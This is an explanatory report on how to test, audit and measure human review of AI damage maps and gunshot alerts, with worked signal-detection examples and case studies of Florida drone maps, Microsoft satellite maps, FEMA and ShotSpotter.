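| Source of image | First labels that differed from the committee's | Labels that still differed after one review |
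|---|---|---|
| Drone | Not recorded | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

One review removed about 44% of the disagreement for both aircraft and satellite images. When the reviewer changed a label, the committee usually agreed (83% of the time for aircraft and 77% for satellites). Most of the remaining disagreement was over labels the reviewer had not changed. People wrote these labels, so the tendency to accept an existing answer is not limited to work with AI. The committee could also be wrong, because it had no ground inspections. The three groups of images came from different disasters and volunteers.

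Several independent opinions may work better than one expert's. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) tested 24 people who marked solar panels in aerial or satellite images. According to Manzini and colleagues, a majority vote in this experiment did better than independent expert review. Solar panels are easier to define than damage, but majority voting would be simple to try.

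Volunteers are also fast. The students typically spent about two seconds or less on each building outline. At two seconds each, 20 people could label the county's 12,000 buildings in about 20 minutes, not counting their training. But the committee overturned more than a third of the students' first satellite labels on review, so labels made at this speed could help decide the order of visits but not who receives aid.

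A county could recruit volunteers before the hurricane season, give them the short entry test that IMPACT Initiatives recommends, and qualify the best scorers to check other people's work. During a storm, two volunteers would label each building separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a small committee would settle disagreements. Volunteers should have images from before and after the storm, at the best resolution available. The county's own staff could spend their time on what remote reviewers cannot do, such as phoning a care home or sending someone to look at a house that appears intact from above.

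## Testing and auditing whether human checking works

A county with well-trained reviewers and clear rules may still not know how many wrong labels those reviewers catch. It cannot tell from the number of overrides, since reviewers may override a label because they spotted a mistake or because they distrust the model in general. A useful test separates these two reasons.

### Skill and suspicion

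Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the task of picking out a signal from background noise. For a map reviewer, the signal is a wrong label. Two rates describe how the reviewer performs:

- *H*, the share of wrong labels that the reviewer rejects;
- *F*, the share of correct labels that the reviewer also rejects.

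Textbooks call *F* the false-alarm rate, but "wrongful rejection rate" avoids confusion with the model's false alarms. The reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones, is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Someone who rejects 84% of wrong labels and 16% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 2. Someone who rejects both kinds equally often has a sensitivity of 0, however many labels they reject.

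The formula assumes that every label raises some doubt in the reviewer, and that wrong labels raise more on average. The doubts for correct and wrong labels form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects a label when the doubt exceeds a threshold, called the criterion, which is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A negative value means the reviewer rejects readily, and a positive value means they need a lot of evidence first.

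A single accuracy score mixes a reviewer's ability to detect errors with their readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, points out that a checker's accuracy can change because it detects errors better or because it rejects more readily. The remedies also differ. A sharper image may help a reviewer detect errors, while an instruction such as "reject only if you can point to the mistake" mainly changes how much evidence they need before rejecting.

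### What one reviewer does to a map

Suppose a map covers 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are destroyed. The model flags 80 of the destroyed buildings and 90 intact ones. A reviewer checks the 170 flags and rejects 60% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the true detections. This reviewer's sensitivity is about 1.5. The table compares the result with two other ways of handling the same flags.

| | Destroyed buildings still flagged | Intact buildings still flagged | Precision | Detection rate |
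|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 90 | 47% | 80% |
| With the reviewer | 72 | 36 | 67% | 72% |
| With random rejections at the same rate | About 51 | About 57 | 47% | About 51% |
| With an equally skilled but more suspicious reviewer | 56 | 14 | 80% | 56% |

The reviewer overrides 62 of the 170 flags, or 36%. Rejecting 36% of the flags at random would give the same override rate, but would leave precision unchanged and lose 29 real detections. An override rate alone therefore shows very little about whether checking works.

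The more suspicious reviewer also has a sensitivity of 1.5, but rejects 84% of false alarms and 30% of true detections. The resulting map is the most precise in the table, but it would be a bad one for a rescue because it omits those true detections. None of the reviewers finds the 20 destroyed buildings that the model missed, because they see only the buildings it flagged.

Even the first reviewer may do harm. This reviewer removes 54 false alarms but also 8 real detections, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 6.75 times as harmful as a false alarm (54 divided by 8). At the ratio of nine used earlier for rescue visits, total harm rises from 270 units for the model alone to 288 with the reviewer. Yet the number of wrong labels falls from 110 to 64, so the review would look like a success if it were judged by accuracy.

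A second person could review the 62 rejections before anyone deletes them. If this person is equally skilled and judges independently, the two together would remove about 32 false alarms and only one real detection, and the harm would fall to about 245 units. Assuming full independence is optimistic, though, because both people would be looking at the same photograph.

### The test procedure

A county could run the first six of these steps before the hurricane season:

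1. *Set the result that stops deployment.* Write down the lowest acceptable performance, and what staff will do instead if the system misses it.
2. *Collect cases with known answers.* These should come from ground inspections after an earlier disaster, not from labels that people assigned from the same images.
3. *Compare three arrangements.* Measure the model alone, people who cannot see its labels, and people checking its labels. Nobody should see the same building twice, because they might remember it.
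4. *Insert known errors.* Plant missed damage as well as false alarms, and give reviewers some buildings that the model did not flag.
5. *Rehearse under real time pressure.* Use the operational software, the expected number of buildings and the actual deadline, with the phones ringing. Run at least one session at night if reviewers will work nights.
6. *Break the results down.* Report sensitivity, precision and detection separately by area, building type and image source.
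7. *Check outcomes on the ground.* After the first real use, inspect a random sample of buildings, including some that the map shows as undamaged.

Breaking corrections down by image source matters because reviewers can change labels in different directions on different images. In Manzini and colleagues' study of student volunteers, the first reviewers raised and lowered damage levels about equally often on labels from crewed aircraft. On satellite labels, they lowered the level in 74% of such changes, mostly to "no damage". The committee then raised the level in 63% of its own changes to satellite labels. A county that recorded only the number of corrections would not notice if its reviewers were mostly lowering damage levels.

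### Whether people and models do better together

Organisations can most easily skip the comparison with the model alone, but research suggests they should not. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is similar to the Cohen's *d* explained earlier. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

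People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

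Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. Again, people did better with AI than without it (0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage.

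Both analyses cover tasks very different from damage mapping, and their results vary too much to predict how one county's reviewers will do. But they support the EDPS's warning that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes. A supplier who shows that analysts work better with its tool than without it has not shown that they do better than the tool alone. If the tool alone would have done better, the county needs to know which errors its reviewers are adding.

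Two other papers suggest how an organisation might improve a poor result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Still, the finding is another reason to send reviewers the results of ground inspections.

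*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) recombined over 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, to test a scheme in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. People who received advice stuck to their own view too often, adopting correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time. When the AI was correct and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

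However, the scheme has a serious weakness for oversight, because when the AI was wrong, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. Tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI. The scheme did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Someone also has to judge every building first, and 22% to 49% of cases then needed a tiebreaker. A planning office with a few hundred flagged parcels could manage this workload, and could add some unflagged parcels to look for ones the model missed. An office that mainly wants people to catch the model's errors should test the scheme on cases the model gets wrong before adopting it.

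### Choosing errors to insert

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports test their screeners by projecting pre-recorded images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. This gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and lets airports measure their performance.

However, inserting known errors to measure reviewers' performance can also change it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, and telling students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If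 a county inserts only shifted building outlines, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not at noticing that half a street is missing. The inserted errors should therefore include every type the system is known to make.

The proportion of errors in a test also affects how well reviewers catch them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people missed a larger share of targets when these appeared in 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%. People also reported fewer targets that were not there, which suggests they needed stronger evidence before reporting one. A rehearsal in which half the labels are wrong would probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in a real storm.

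The correct labels in the test need to be chosen as carefully as the wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. On a damage map, one such statement could be a correct "intact" label on the only house left standing in a flattened street.

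During a test, reviewers should also believe that the labels come from the model, as they do in real work. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI, rather than a person, had given it. Planning officers who check enforcement flags against homeowners could well react the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

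Hunter and colleagues set out how to run such a drill safely. The organisers first choose mistakes that are neither obvious nor trivial, or a range of severities if they are unsure what reviewers ought to notice. They then choose between an unannounced drill in live work, which is more realistic, and a training session, which is safer when decisions are urgent or irreversible. An emergency centre should therefore run drills only in training exercises. A planning office could plant errors in an ordinary week if its software stops any planted case from becoming a real notice.

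After the drill, the organisers check that it caused no harm and explain the results to participants. They also watch for side effects, such as staff becoming anxious or starting to reject everything. Hunter and colleagues suggest a simple warning for someone who misses an error, then training if the problem continues. If many people miss the same error, the organisation should change the process instead.

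### How many errors a test needs

The precision of the result depends on the number of wrong labels in the test, not the number of buildings. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 wrong labels, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%.

Collecting 200 errors takes a long time when errors are rare. If 2% of labels are wrong, reviewers have to check 10,000 labels, which would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. Planting errors until 5% of labels are wrong reduces this to 4,000 labels, which eight reviewers sharing the work could check in under three hours. Each reviewer would see only about 25 errors, so the test would measure the group well but could not rank individuals. Eight people are also a small sample of everyone who might work a night shift, so the real uncertainty is larger than these ranges imply.

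A perfect score in a small test needs caution, because the sensitivity formula breaks down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100% and *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a common correction, which adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors in the test. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 10 errors then scores 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The same correction applies to wrongful rejections.

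Data can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. As a rule of thumb, if inspectors visit *n* randomly chosen buildings and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. This upper limit is about 3% after 100 error-free visits, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free visits.

The same problem affects the search for missed damage. In the example above, the 830 unflagged buildings include 20 destroyed ones. Inspectors who visit 100 of the 830 at random would find two or three destroyed buildings on average, and would have a 7% chance of finding none. A county that cannot visit more should report that the number of missed buildings is uncertain rather than that it found few.

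### Checking on the ground

Ground inspections are the best check on the whole process, but they need to be matched to the map carefully. Manzini and colleagues found only two earlier comparisons between automated damage labels and ground inspections. In the larger one, researchers applied each inspection record to every building within 20 metres, so a record for one house could also count for its neighbour. Inspectors and image analysts also use different damage categories, with no agreed way to convert between them. A county should decide in advance which inspection results count as "destroyed" on its map, and have inspectors record the building outline's number with each result.

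Inspectors should not see the map's label before making their own assessment, or they may be inclined to confirm it. They also need to visit soon, before repairs and demolition change the evidence. A planning office has an easier task because most buildings remain in place. It can add a few random unflagged parcels to each week's site visits, which over a year would give a reasonable estimate of what the model and its reviewers miss.

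### Setting the result that stops deployment

For the invented map, a county might decide not to send crews by it in any of these cases:

- the total harm, with a miss counted as nine false alarms, is greater than under the county's existing manual process;
- the lower end of the plausible range for wrong labels caught is below 50%;
- the detection rate after review is below 65% in any district with enough cases to judge.

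These thresholds are illustrative. The second uses the lower end of the range so that a small test cannot pass by luck. Catching 12 of 20 errors would fail because the true rate could be as low as 39%. Catching 120 of 200 would pass because the lower limit is then 53%.

If the model alone passes and the reviewed map fails, the county should change or drop the review step instead of the model. In the example, the county could stop reviewers from deleting flags but still let them move flags to the end of the visiting list. That would keep the 8 real detections and put most of the false alarms last. If both fail, staff use the fallback, and the county repeats the test after any fix. The same rule should apply in operation, because a system that passed earlier can fail with a new model version or a different kind of storm.

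### The logs an auditor needs

A test shows what reviewers can do on one day. Logs help an auditor find out whether they continue to do it.

| Log entry | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Image, outlines, model version, label and score | Whether errors followed an update or a poor image |
| Which outputs went to a reviewer and which did not | Which parts of the map nobody checked |
| The reviewer's judgement before seeing the model's label, where the process includes one | Whether seeing the label corrected or misled the reviewer |
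| Time of opening and deciding, and the evidence opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the error |
| Decision, short reason, and any later change by a manager | Who made the final choice |
| Version approved and version released | Whether corrections reached the people using the map |
| Errors found later, with severity and date of discovery | What got through, and for how long |

The last row draws on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated research work this way. The companies would also record what kind of human review each output had and how much AI helped with the review.

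Logging which evidence a reviewer opens is useful because people cannot find an error in a source they never consult. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking company figures caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. In one set of trials, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. Human reviewers are less consistent, so a record that they opened a photograph shows only that they had the chance to notice an error.

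Recording the released version is useful because corrections can go missing before release. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found and removed fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. A map office could make the same mistake by exporting the wrong layer.

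New entries should never overwrite old ones. Manzini and colleagues could not calculate how many of the initial drone labels their reviewers had changed, because the labelling software had not kept the originals. They noticed this only after all the first reviews were complete.

### Patterns that suggest routine approval

An auditor can start by looking for signs of fatigue or pressure, such as reviewers overriding the AI less often as a shift goes on. The auditor can also look for approvals that reviewers give regardless of the evidence.

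| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals at a steady pace, whether the image is clear or not | The cases were all simple | Have a colleague repeat a random sample |
| Approvals continue while source images fail to load | The reviewer used another source | Ask which one, and look for it in the log |
| As many overrides among high-confidence labels as among doubtful ones | The model's scores are unreliable | Compare the scores with ground inspections |
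| Overrides almost always remove damage and never add it | The reviewer sees only flagged buildings | Include unflagged buildings in the queue |
| Planted errors approved as often as correct labels | The errors were invisible in the image | Let an expert examine them without a time limit |

The last pattern is the strongest evidence, because it means the reviewer's sensitivity is close to zero. Without planted errors, an auditor can still make a rough estimate from ground inspections. If these show that 5% of the model's labels are wrong, a reviewer who approves 400 typical labels in a row has probably missed about 20 errors. A long run of approvals is reassuring only if a separate check has shown that the model is rarely wrong.

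## Stated and actual oversight in emergency operations

Outsiders seldom get to see logs like these for an emergency system. They have to piece together the human role from research papers, catalogue entries, news reports and court documents. In doing so, it helps to distinguish three gaps between stated and actual oversight, because each needs a different remedy:

- *No checking:* nobody looks at some of the outputs.
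- *Blind checking:* someone looks, but the evidence they have cannot reveal the errors that matter.
- *Unmeasured checking:* someone looks and could find errors, but nobody knows whether the output is better as a result.

### Drone maps after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

The Florida damage maps have an unusually clear record of who checked them. Manzini and colleagues report that research team members inspected every output by hand before emergency managers received it. The model assessed 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, taking 18 minutes in total, or less than three seconds per building. The inspection probably took much longer. At 20 seconds per building, the pace assumed earlier for a county's analysts, it would have taken about 2.3 hours.

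The inspectors had good reason to expect errors. The model's test score of 0.554, mentioned earlier, is a macro F1. F1 combines precision (*P*) and detection rate (*R*) for one damage class:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A precision of 60% and a detection rate of 75% give an F1 of 0.67. A low value for either pulls the score down sharply, so a model with perfect precision that finds only 10% of destroyed buildings gets 0.18. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so a class with 50 buildings counts as much as one with 3,000.

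With a macro F1 of 0.554, the share of correct labels could be well above or below 55.4%, depending on how common each class is. The measure also treats all confusions alike, although labelling a destroyed house "undamaged" is much worse for a rescue than confusing minor with major damage.

When Manzini and colleagues corrected misaligned building outlines at Dekle Beach, 18 of 46 labels (39.1%) changed. They write that misalignment degraded the model's performance by at least 39.1%, but this overstates what they measured, because the figure is the share of labels that changed, not an error rate. On their test buildings, macro F1 was 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones, a drop of about 5%. The loss at Dekle Beach may have been larger, but its size is unknown.

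The inspection changed what managers received at least once, when the team withheld the Dekle Beach map because the image was too coarse. The total of 415 buildings seems to include the buildings on that map, because the imagery reported for Helene equals the combined size of the Dekle Beach file and the only other file. If so, managers received labels for about 369 buildings.

The team did not always correct the outputs it inspected. In their companion paper on the operation, Manzini and colleagues explain that the team had to fix misaligned outlines by hand or tolerate them when resources were strained. In an example from Pennsylvania, six of seven labels differed between the aligned and misaligned outlines. The inspectors also worked remotely from aerial images, so they could not see damage visible only from the ground.

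After the two hurricanes, the researchers formally trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies. The training covered the limits of aerial images, which way the model tends to err, and how to plan drone flights that suit the model. Of the 21 people who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven answered "maybe" and one answered "no".

The practitioners showed little interest in accuracy. They asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model, and focused mostly on whether its outputs would fit their existing work. This is understandable, because a manager needs a usable map in time and may assume that someone else has checked it, as someone had in Florida. But Manzini and colleagues consider their own oversight unsustainable and want to package the system so that agencies can run it without them. People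 like these trainees would then have to do the checking, and they would need to care about accuracy much more than they did in the training.

The researchers hoped that such a system would let managers decide at least a day earlier. Slow image delivery worked against this, so they now recommend taking computers into the field. In the Florida case, well-qualified inspectors checked the labels, but the researchers do not report how many were corrected and have no measures of the system's impact.

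### Satellite damage maps

Satellite maps can cover tens of thousands of buildings, too many for a small team to inspect one by one. Microsoft's AI for Good lab, which has supported responses to 31 disasters since early 2023, instead has people train a new model for each disaster and then check a sample of its results. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the lab's current platform.

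An analyst marks some intact and damaged buildings on an image taken after the disaster. The platform trains a model on that image alone and uses it to label every pixel. Each building's score is the share of its pixels labelled damaged. The analyst reviews the map and can add labels and retrain the model, which takes one to two hours per round. To estimate the map's errors, an analyst then labels a validation sample by eye, and the software calculates precision and the detection rate.

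The table shows the results for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, and Cyclone Gezani, which hit Toamasina in Madagascar in early 2026.

| Area | Detection rate | Precision | Estimated damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River, Jamaica | 96% | 82% | 31,000 |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | 86% | 71% | 18,000 |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica (aerial images) | 76% | 91% | 20,000 |
| Toamasina, February | 97% | 79% | 23,000 |
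| Toamasina, March (smaller area) | 83% | 87% | 13,000 |

Publishing such figures for each map is good practice, since they differ significantly between maps. In St. Elizabeth, the map missed about a quarter of the damaged buildings that a person could identify in the images. But Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that, without a field survey, the figures only measure agreement with an expert's reading of the images. If a building's damage isn't visible in the images and both the model and the expert label it undamaged, that label counts as correct.

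Cloud was a bigger obstacle in Jamaica, where it hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in Black River. The map marked these buildings as unknown, but the published damage total seems to include some of them. The 31,000 damaged buildings are reported as 62% of those large enough to assess, which implies about 50,000 buildings, but only 45,000 were visible. The reported 95% interval of 26,000 to 37,000 may not fully reflect this uncertainty, because damage can be heavier or lighter in hidden areas than in visible ones.

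In Toamasina, many buildings that the February map showed as damaged appeared undamaged on the March map. Repairs, clean-up, different viewing conditions or model error could explain the change. Robinson and colleagues warn that comparing the two maps cannot distinguish these causes without better alignment and known error rates, so an agency should not use the difference to measure recovery.

Field evidence exists for a few of the lab's maps. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, its model had a precision of 86% and a detection rate of 80% against conditions on the ground. An outside test of its maps of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey was less favourable. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared the Microsoft map and a similar Google map with the condition of 25 hospitals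 and 13 dialysis centres. Each map identified three of the seven damaged facilities. Of the 31 undamaged facilities, Microsoft's map wrongly showed damage at two and Google's at one.

The results look quite different when separated by the kind of evidence used to judge the maps. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Facilities | Source of the correct answer | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's map | Found by Google's map |
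|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two people looking at satellite images | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dialysis centres | Data from the ground | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Microsoft's map showed all the damage that people had identified from satellite images and none of the damage known from ground data. With only seven damaged facilities, this could be chance, and hospitals may also be easier to assess because they are often larger. But we would expect this pattern if people checking the map against satellite images miss the same damage as the model. It is also consistent with Manzini and colleagues' finding that people often label the same building differently when they use drone images instead of satellite images.

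Ramachandran and colleagues reviewed overhead images of 50 health facilities and found six that appeared completely destroyed, with substantial rubble, but that one or both maps had failed to mark as damaged. A reviewer could have caught these errors by checking images of buildings labelled undamaged. Robinson and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rubble that falls outside a building's outline. HASTE now also calculates damage within 10 and 20 metres of each outline, which should help, but the team still lists missed rubble as a limitation.

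Robinson and colleagues report that two other satellite services, UNOSAT (the United Nations satellite centre) and Copernicus (the EU's emergency mapping service), rely on expert interpretation to produce their maps. The Florida researchers, however, list UNOSAT among the organisations reportedly using automated damage models. Both accounts could be true of different maps, so anyone who receives a UNOSAT map should ask how its labels were made.

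The European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed the quality of all the Copernicus maps for the earthquakes in Turkey, according to *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning for building-level earthquake damage assessment*, a study that used the data. A review by a separate body is more independent than a supplier checking its own work.

Automation may soon extend to the checking. Robinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could make a first assessment of damage and explain its labels to the analyst, but they regard its reliability as an open question. Chen and colleagues found that such a model may report damage merely because the request names a well-known disaster site.

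### FEMA's damage model

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses its damage assessment model to reduce the number of buildings that people review. The model combines aerial and satellite images with data on building characteristics, wind speeds and a hurricane's path. According to *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, FEMA first deployed the model in 2022, and after Hurricane Ian it cut the number of structures needing human review from over one million to 77,000. The OECD does not vet the descriptions in its catalogue.

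Reducing the number of structures that analysts must assess from one million to 77,000 saves a lot of labour. Dewberry's *Geospatial Damage Assessments* (2021), a blog post by an engineering firm that does this work, puts the traditional pace at 100 visual assessments an hour per analyst. At that pace, one million structures would take 10,000 hours and 77,000 would take 770. FEMA aims to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours (*Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*, 2025). If each analyst works eight hours a day, meeting that deadline would take about 417 analysts for one million structures and 33 for 77,000.

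Reviewing every structure was therefore hardly realistic, but the 77,000 figure measures the work saved, not the quality of the result. People apparently did not need to review the other structures, which numbered about 923,000. If 1% of these had serious damage, more than 9,000 damaged buildings would have gone unreviewed. The OECD entry does not explain how the model selected structures for human review, how often it wrongly left out a damaged one, or how many errors the reviewers found.

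FEMA could estimate the omissions with little work. Checking a random 3,000 of the structures left out would take analysts 30 hours at Dewberry's pace. If they found no damage, the true rate would be below about 0.1%, or roughly 920 buildings, by the rule of thumb described earlier. Some damage doesn't show in images, so FEMA would also need to visit a few hundred of the buildings.

GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response* reports that FEMA has a national map layer of structures larger than 400 square feet (37 square metres). If the damage model relies on this layer alone, it will not assess smaller homes, so nobody will see a damage label for them that they could question.

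These omissions could affect who gets help. *Emergency Management*, an article by the mapping software company Esri, credits damage assessments after Hurricane Ian with $78.3 million in assistance to survivors. The assessments combined AI, crowdsourcing and images from satellites, aircraft and the ground, so the amount does not show how much the model contributed. Still, the article suggests that the model's output can be a main basis for aid. If so, the US memorandum on high-impact AI would require FEMA to test the model and provide suitable oversight.

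Federal agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses. Potomac Officers Club's *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, added the damage assessments to its inventory. An inventory entry can show that a system exists, but it is a poor source of evidence about oversight. The standard items in an archived version of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) are a description, the AI techniques, the stage of development and a contact address.

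One entry in the archived inventory shows that agencies can describe the human role well. It covers a tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. Analysts confirm or reject each finding in the reports that the tool flags, and privacy experts can review the decisions of both the tool and the analysts. FEMA's page on its damage assessment outputs does not mention human review. Both the entry and the page would be more useful if they included the number of errors that reviewers find.

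### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter uses microphones on utility poles and street lights to locate possible gunfire and alert the police. Its algorithm classifies each loud bang, then a human reviewer listens to the recording before the company publishes an alert. When reporters pressed chief executive Ralph Clark about possible errors by the algorithm, he said that anything it classifies as a gunshot "has to have eyes and ears on it", according to the Associated Press article *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*.

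ShotSpotter published less about how its reviewers decide. Associated Press (AP) reporter Garance Burke obtained a confidential 19-page operations document that the company had argued in court was a trade secret. According to the AP, the document gives reviewers broad discretion to overrule the algorithm. They listen for the cadence of gunfire and check whether the sound's visual pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree", though compelling audio can outweigh every other sign.

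Reviewers therefore have real power but little time to use it. The document refers to "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind", while the company has committed to classifying sounds in under a minute. Experts told the Associated Press that this pressure could lead reviewers to label doubtful sounds as gunshots.

A human reviewer's override can create an alert as well as prevent one. In a Chicago murder case, ShotSpotter's algorithm classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Police and prosecutors used ShotSpotter data as evidence in charging Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. Nobody has shown whether the reviewer or the algorithm was right.

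In 2021, ShotSpotter stated that its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. This rate shows that they did not simply approve everything, but, as with the map reviewers discussed earlier, it does not on its own show that they improved the results.

ShotSpotter defends its reviewers by saying that data from millions of incidents prove human review adds accuracy and consistency. It also cites an overall accuracy of 97%, verified by a firm it commissioned. However, that figure covers the algorithm and reviewers together, so it does not measure what the reviewers contribute.

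Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, asked whether the system would perform better with a reviewer than alone. Morrison had helped run a study in which every human listener identified voices less accurately than software. Recognising gunshots is a different task, so the result may not apply, but it shows why ShotSpotter should test its system with and without reviewers.

To test ShotSpotter's reviewers, the company would need recordings of known gunshots, fireworks and other noises, classified once by the algorithm alone and once with a reviewer working at normal speed. Police records cannot replace this test. Chicago's Inspector General counted 244 arrests and 152 recovered guns for 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group. The low numbers raise doubts about the value of the alerts, but someone can fire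 a gun and leave before the police arrive.

### Locating the gap

The four systems differ most in what their reviewers can see and in what anyone has measured.

| System | Stated oversight | What reviewers can see and change | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida drone maps | Researchers inspect every output | Drone images and outlines; they can realign outlines or withhold a map | Model performance on earlier disasters |
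| Microsoft's satellite maps | Analysts train the model, review the map and check a sample | Satellite or aerial images; they can relabel and retrain | Errors in the map, mostly judged from images |
| FEMA's damage model | People review a reduced number of structures | Not described in the OECD entry | Reduction in the number to review |
| ShotSpotter | People check every published gunshot | Recordings and sound patterns; they can overrule the algorithm | Accuracy of algorithm and reviewers together |

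*No checking* is the easiest gap to find. An auditor can ask how many outputs the system produced and how many a person opened. FEMA's figures come close to showing this, since they imply that most structures needed no review. The remedy is to check a random sample of the structures that no one reviewed and to mark unreviewed labels clearly.

*Blind checking*, where reviewers see only the evidence the model used, is easier to overlook because the records can show that a person reviewed every case. The auditor should ask what other evidence the reviewers had. Hiring enough analysts to inspect all one million structures after Hurricane Ian would close the first gap, but their checks would still be blind if they looked only at the model's images. Fixing this requires independent evidence, such as observations from ground visits.

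To find *unmeasured checking*, the auditor should ask for the labels before and after review, along with the correct answers for a sample. In Florida, the team could have saved both versions of each map and later visited some buildings where the versions differed and some where they agreed. That would have shown how many errors the inspection removed and how many it introduced. Without such evidence, the effect of the checking is unknown, since even well-qualified reviewers can fail to improve a map.

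A system can have all three gaps at once. Measurement should start before the other two are closed, because checking a small random sample with ground visits can reveal all three.

### The wider humanitarian record

Few studies of AI in emergencies document operations like these. *From innovation to implementation* (Jose, Mueen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 scholarly publications and 17 organisational reports on humanitarian AI. Only nine of the 74 (12.2%) documented operational use, and another three described pilots or limited field trials. Fifty (67.6%) described prototypes or tests on historical data.

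Seven records (9.5%) discussed human oversight. The other 67 may have left out routine checking or described prototypes that did not need oversight yet. Someone designing oversight for a flood or earthquake will therefore find few examples to learn from. The review also found that few studies evaluated how AI affected decisions or outcomes. Most reported technical measures such as accuracy, precision and F1.

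The organisations' reports gave more attention to governance than scholarly papers did. Several described AI use growing faster than the policies and staff guidance needed to govern it. Technical papers were more likely to discuss a specific risk, such as secure data sharing, than who was responsible for a system. An agency that reads only the technical papers could therefore learn how to build a damage model but find little guidance on who should be able to stop it.

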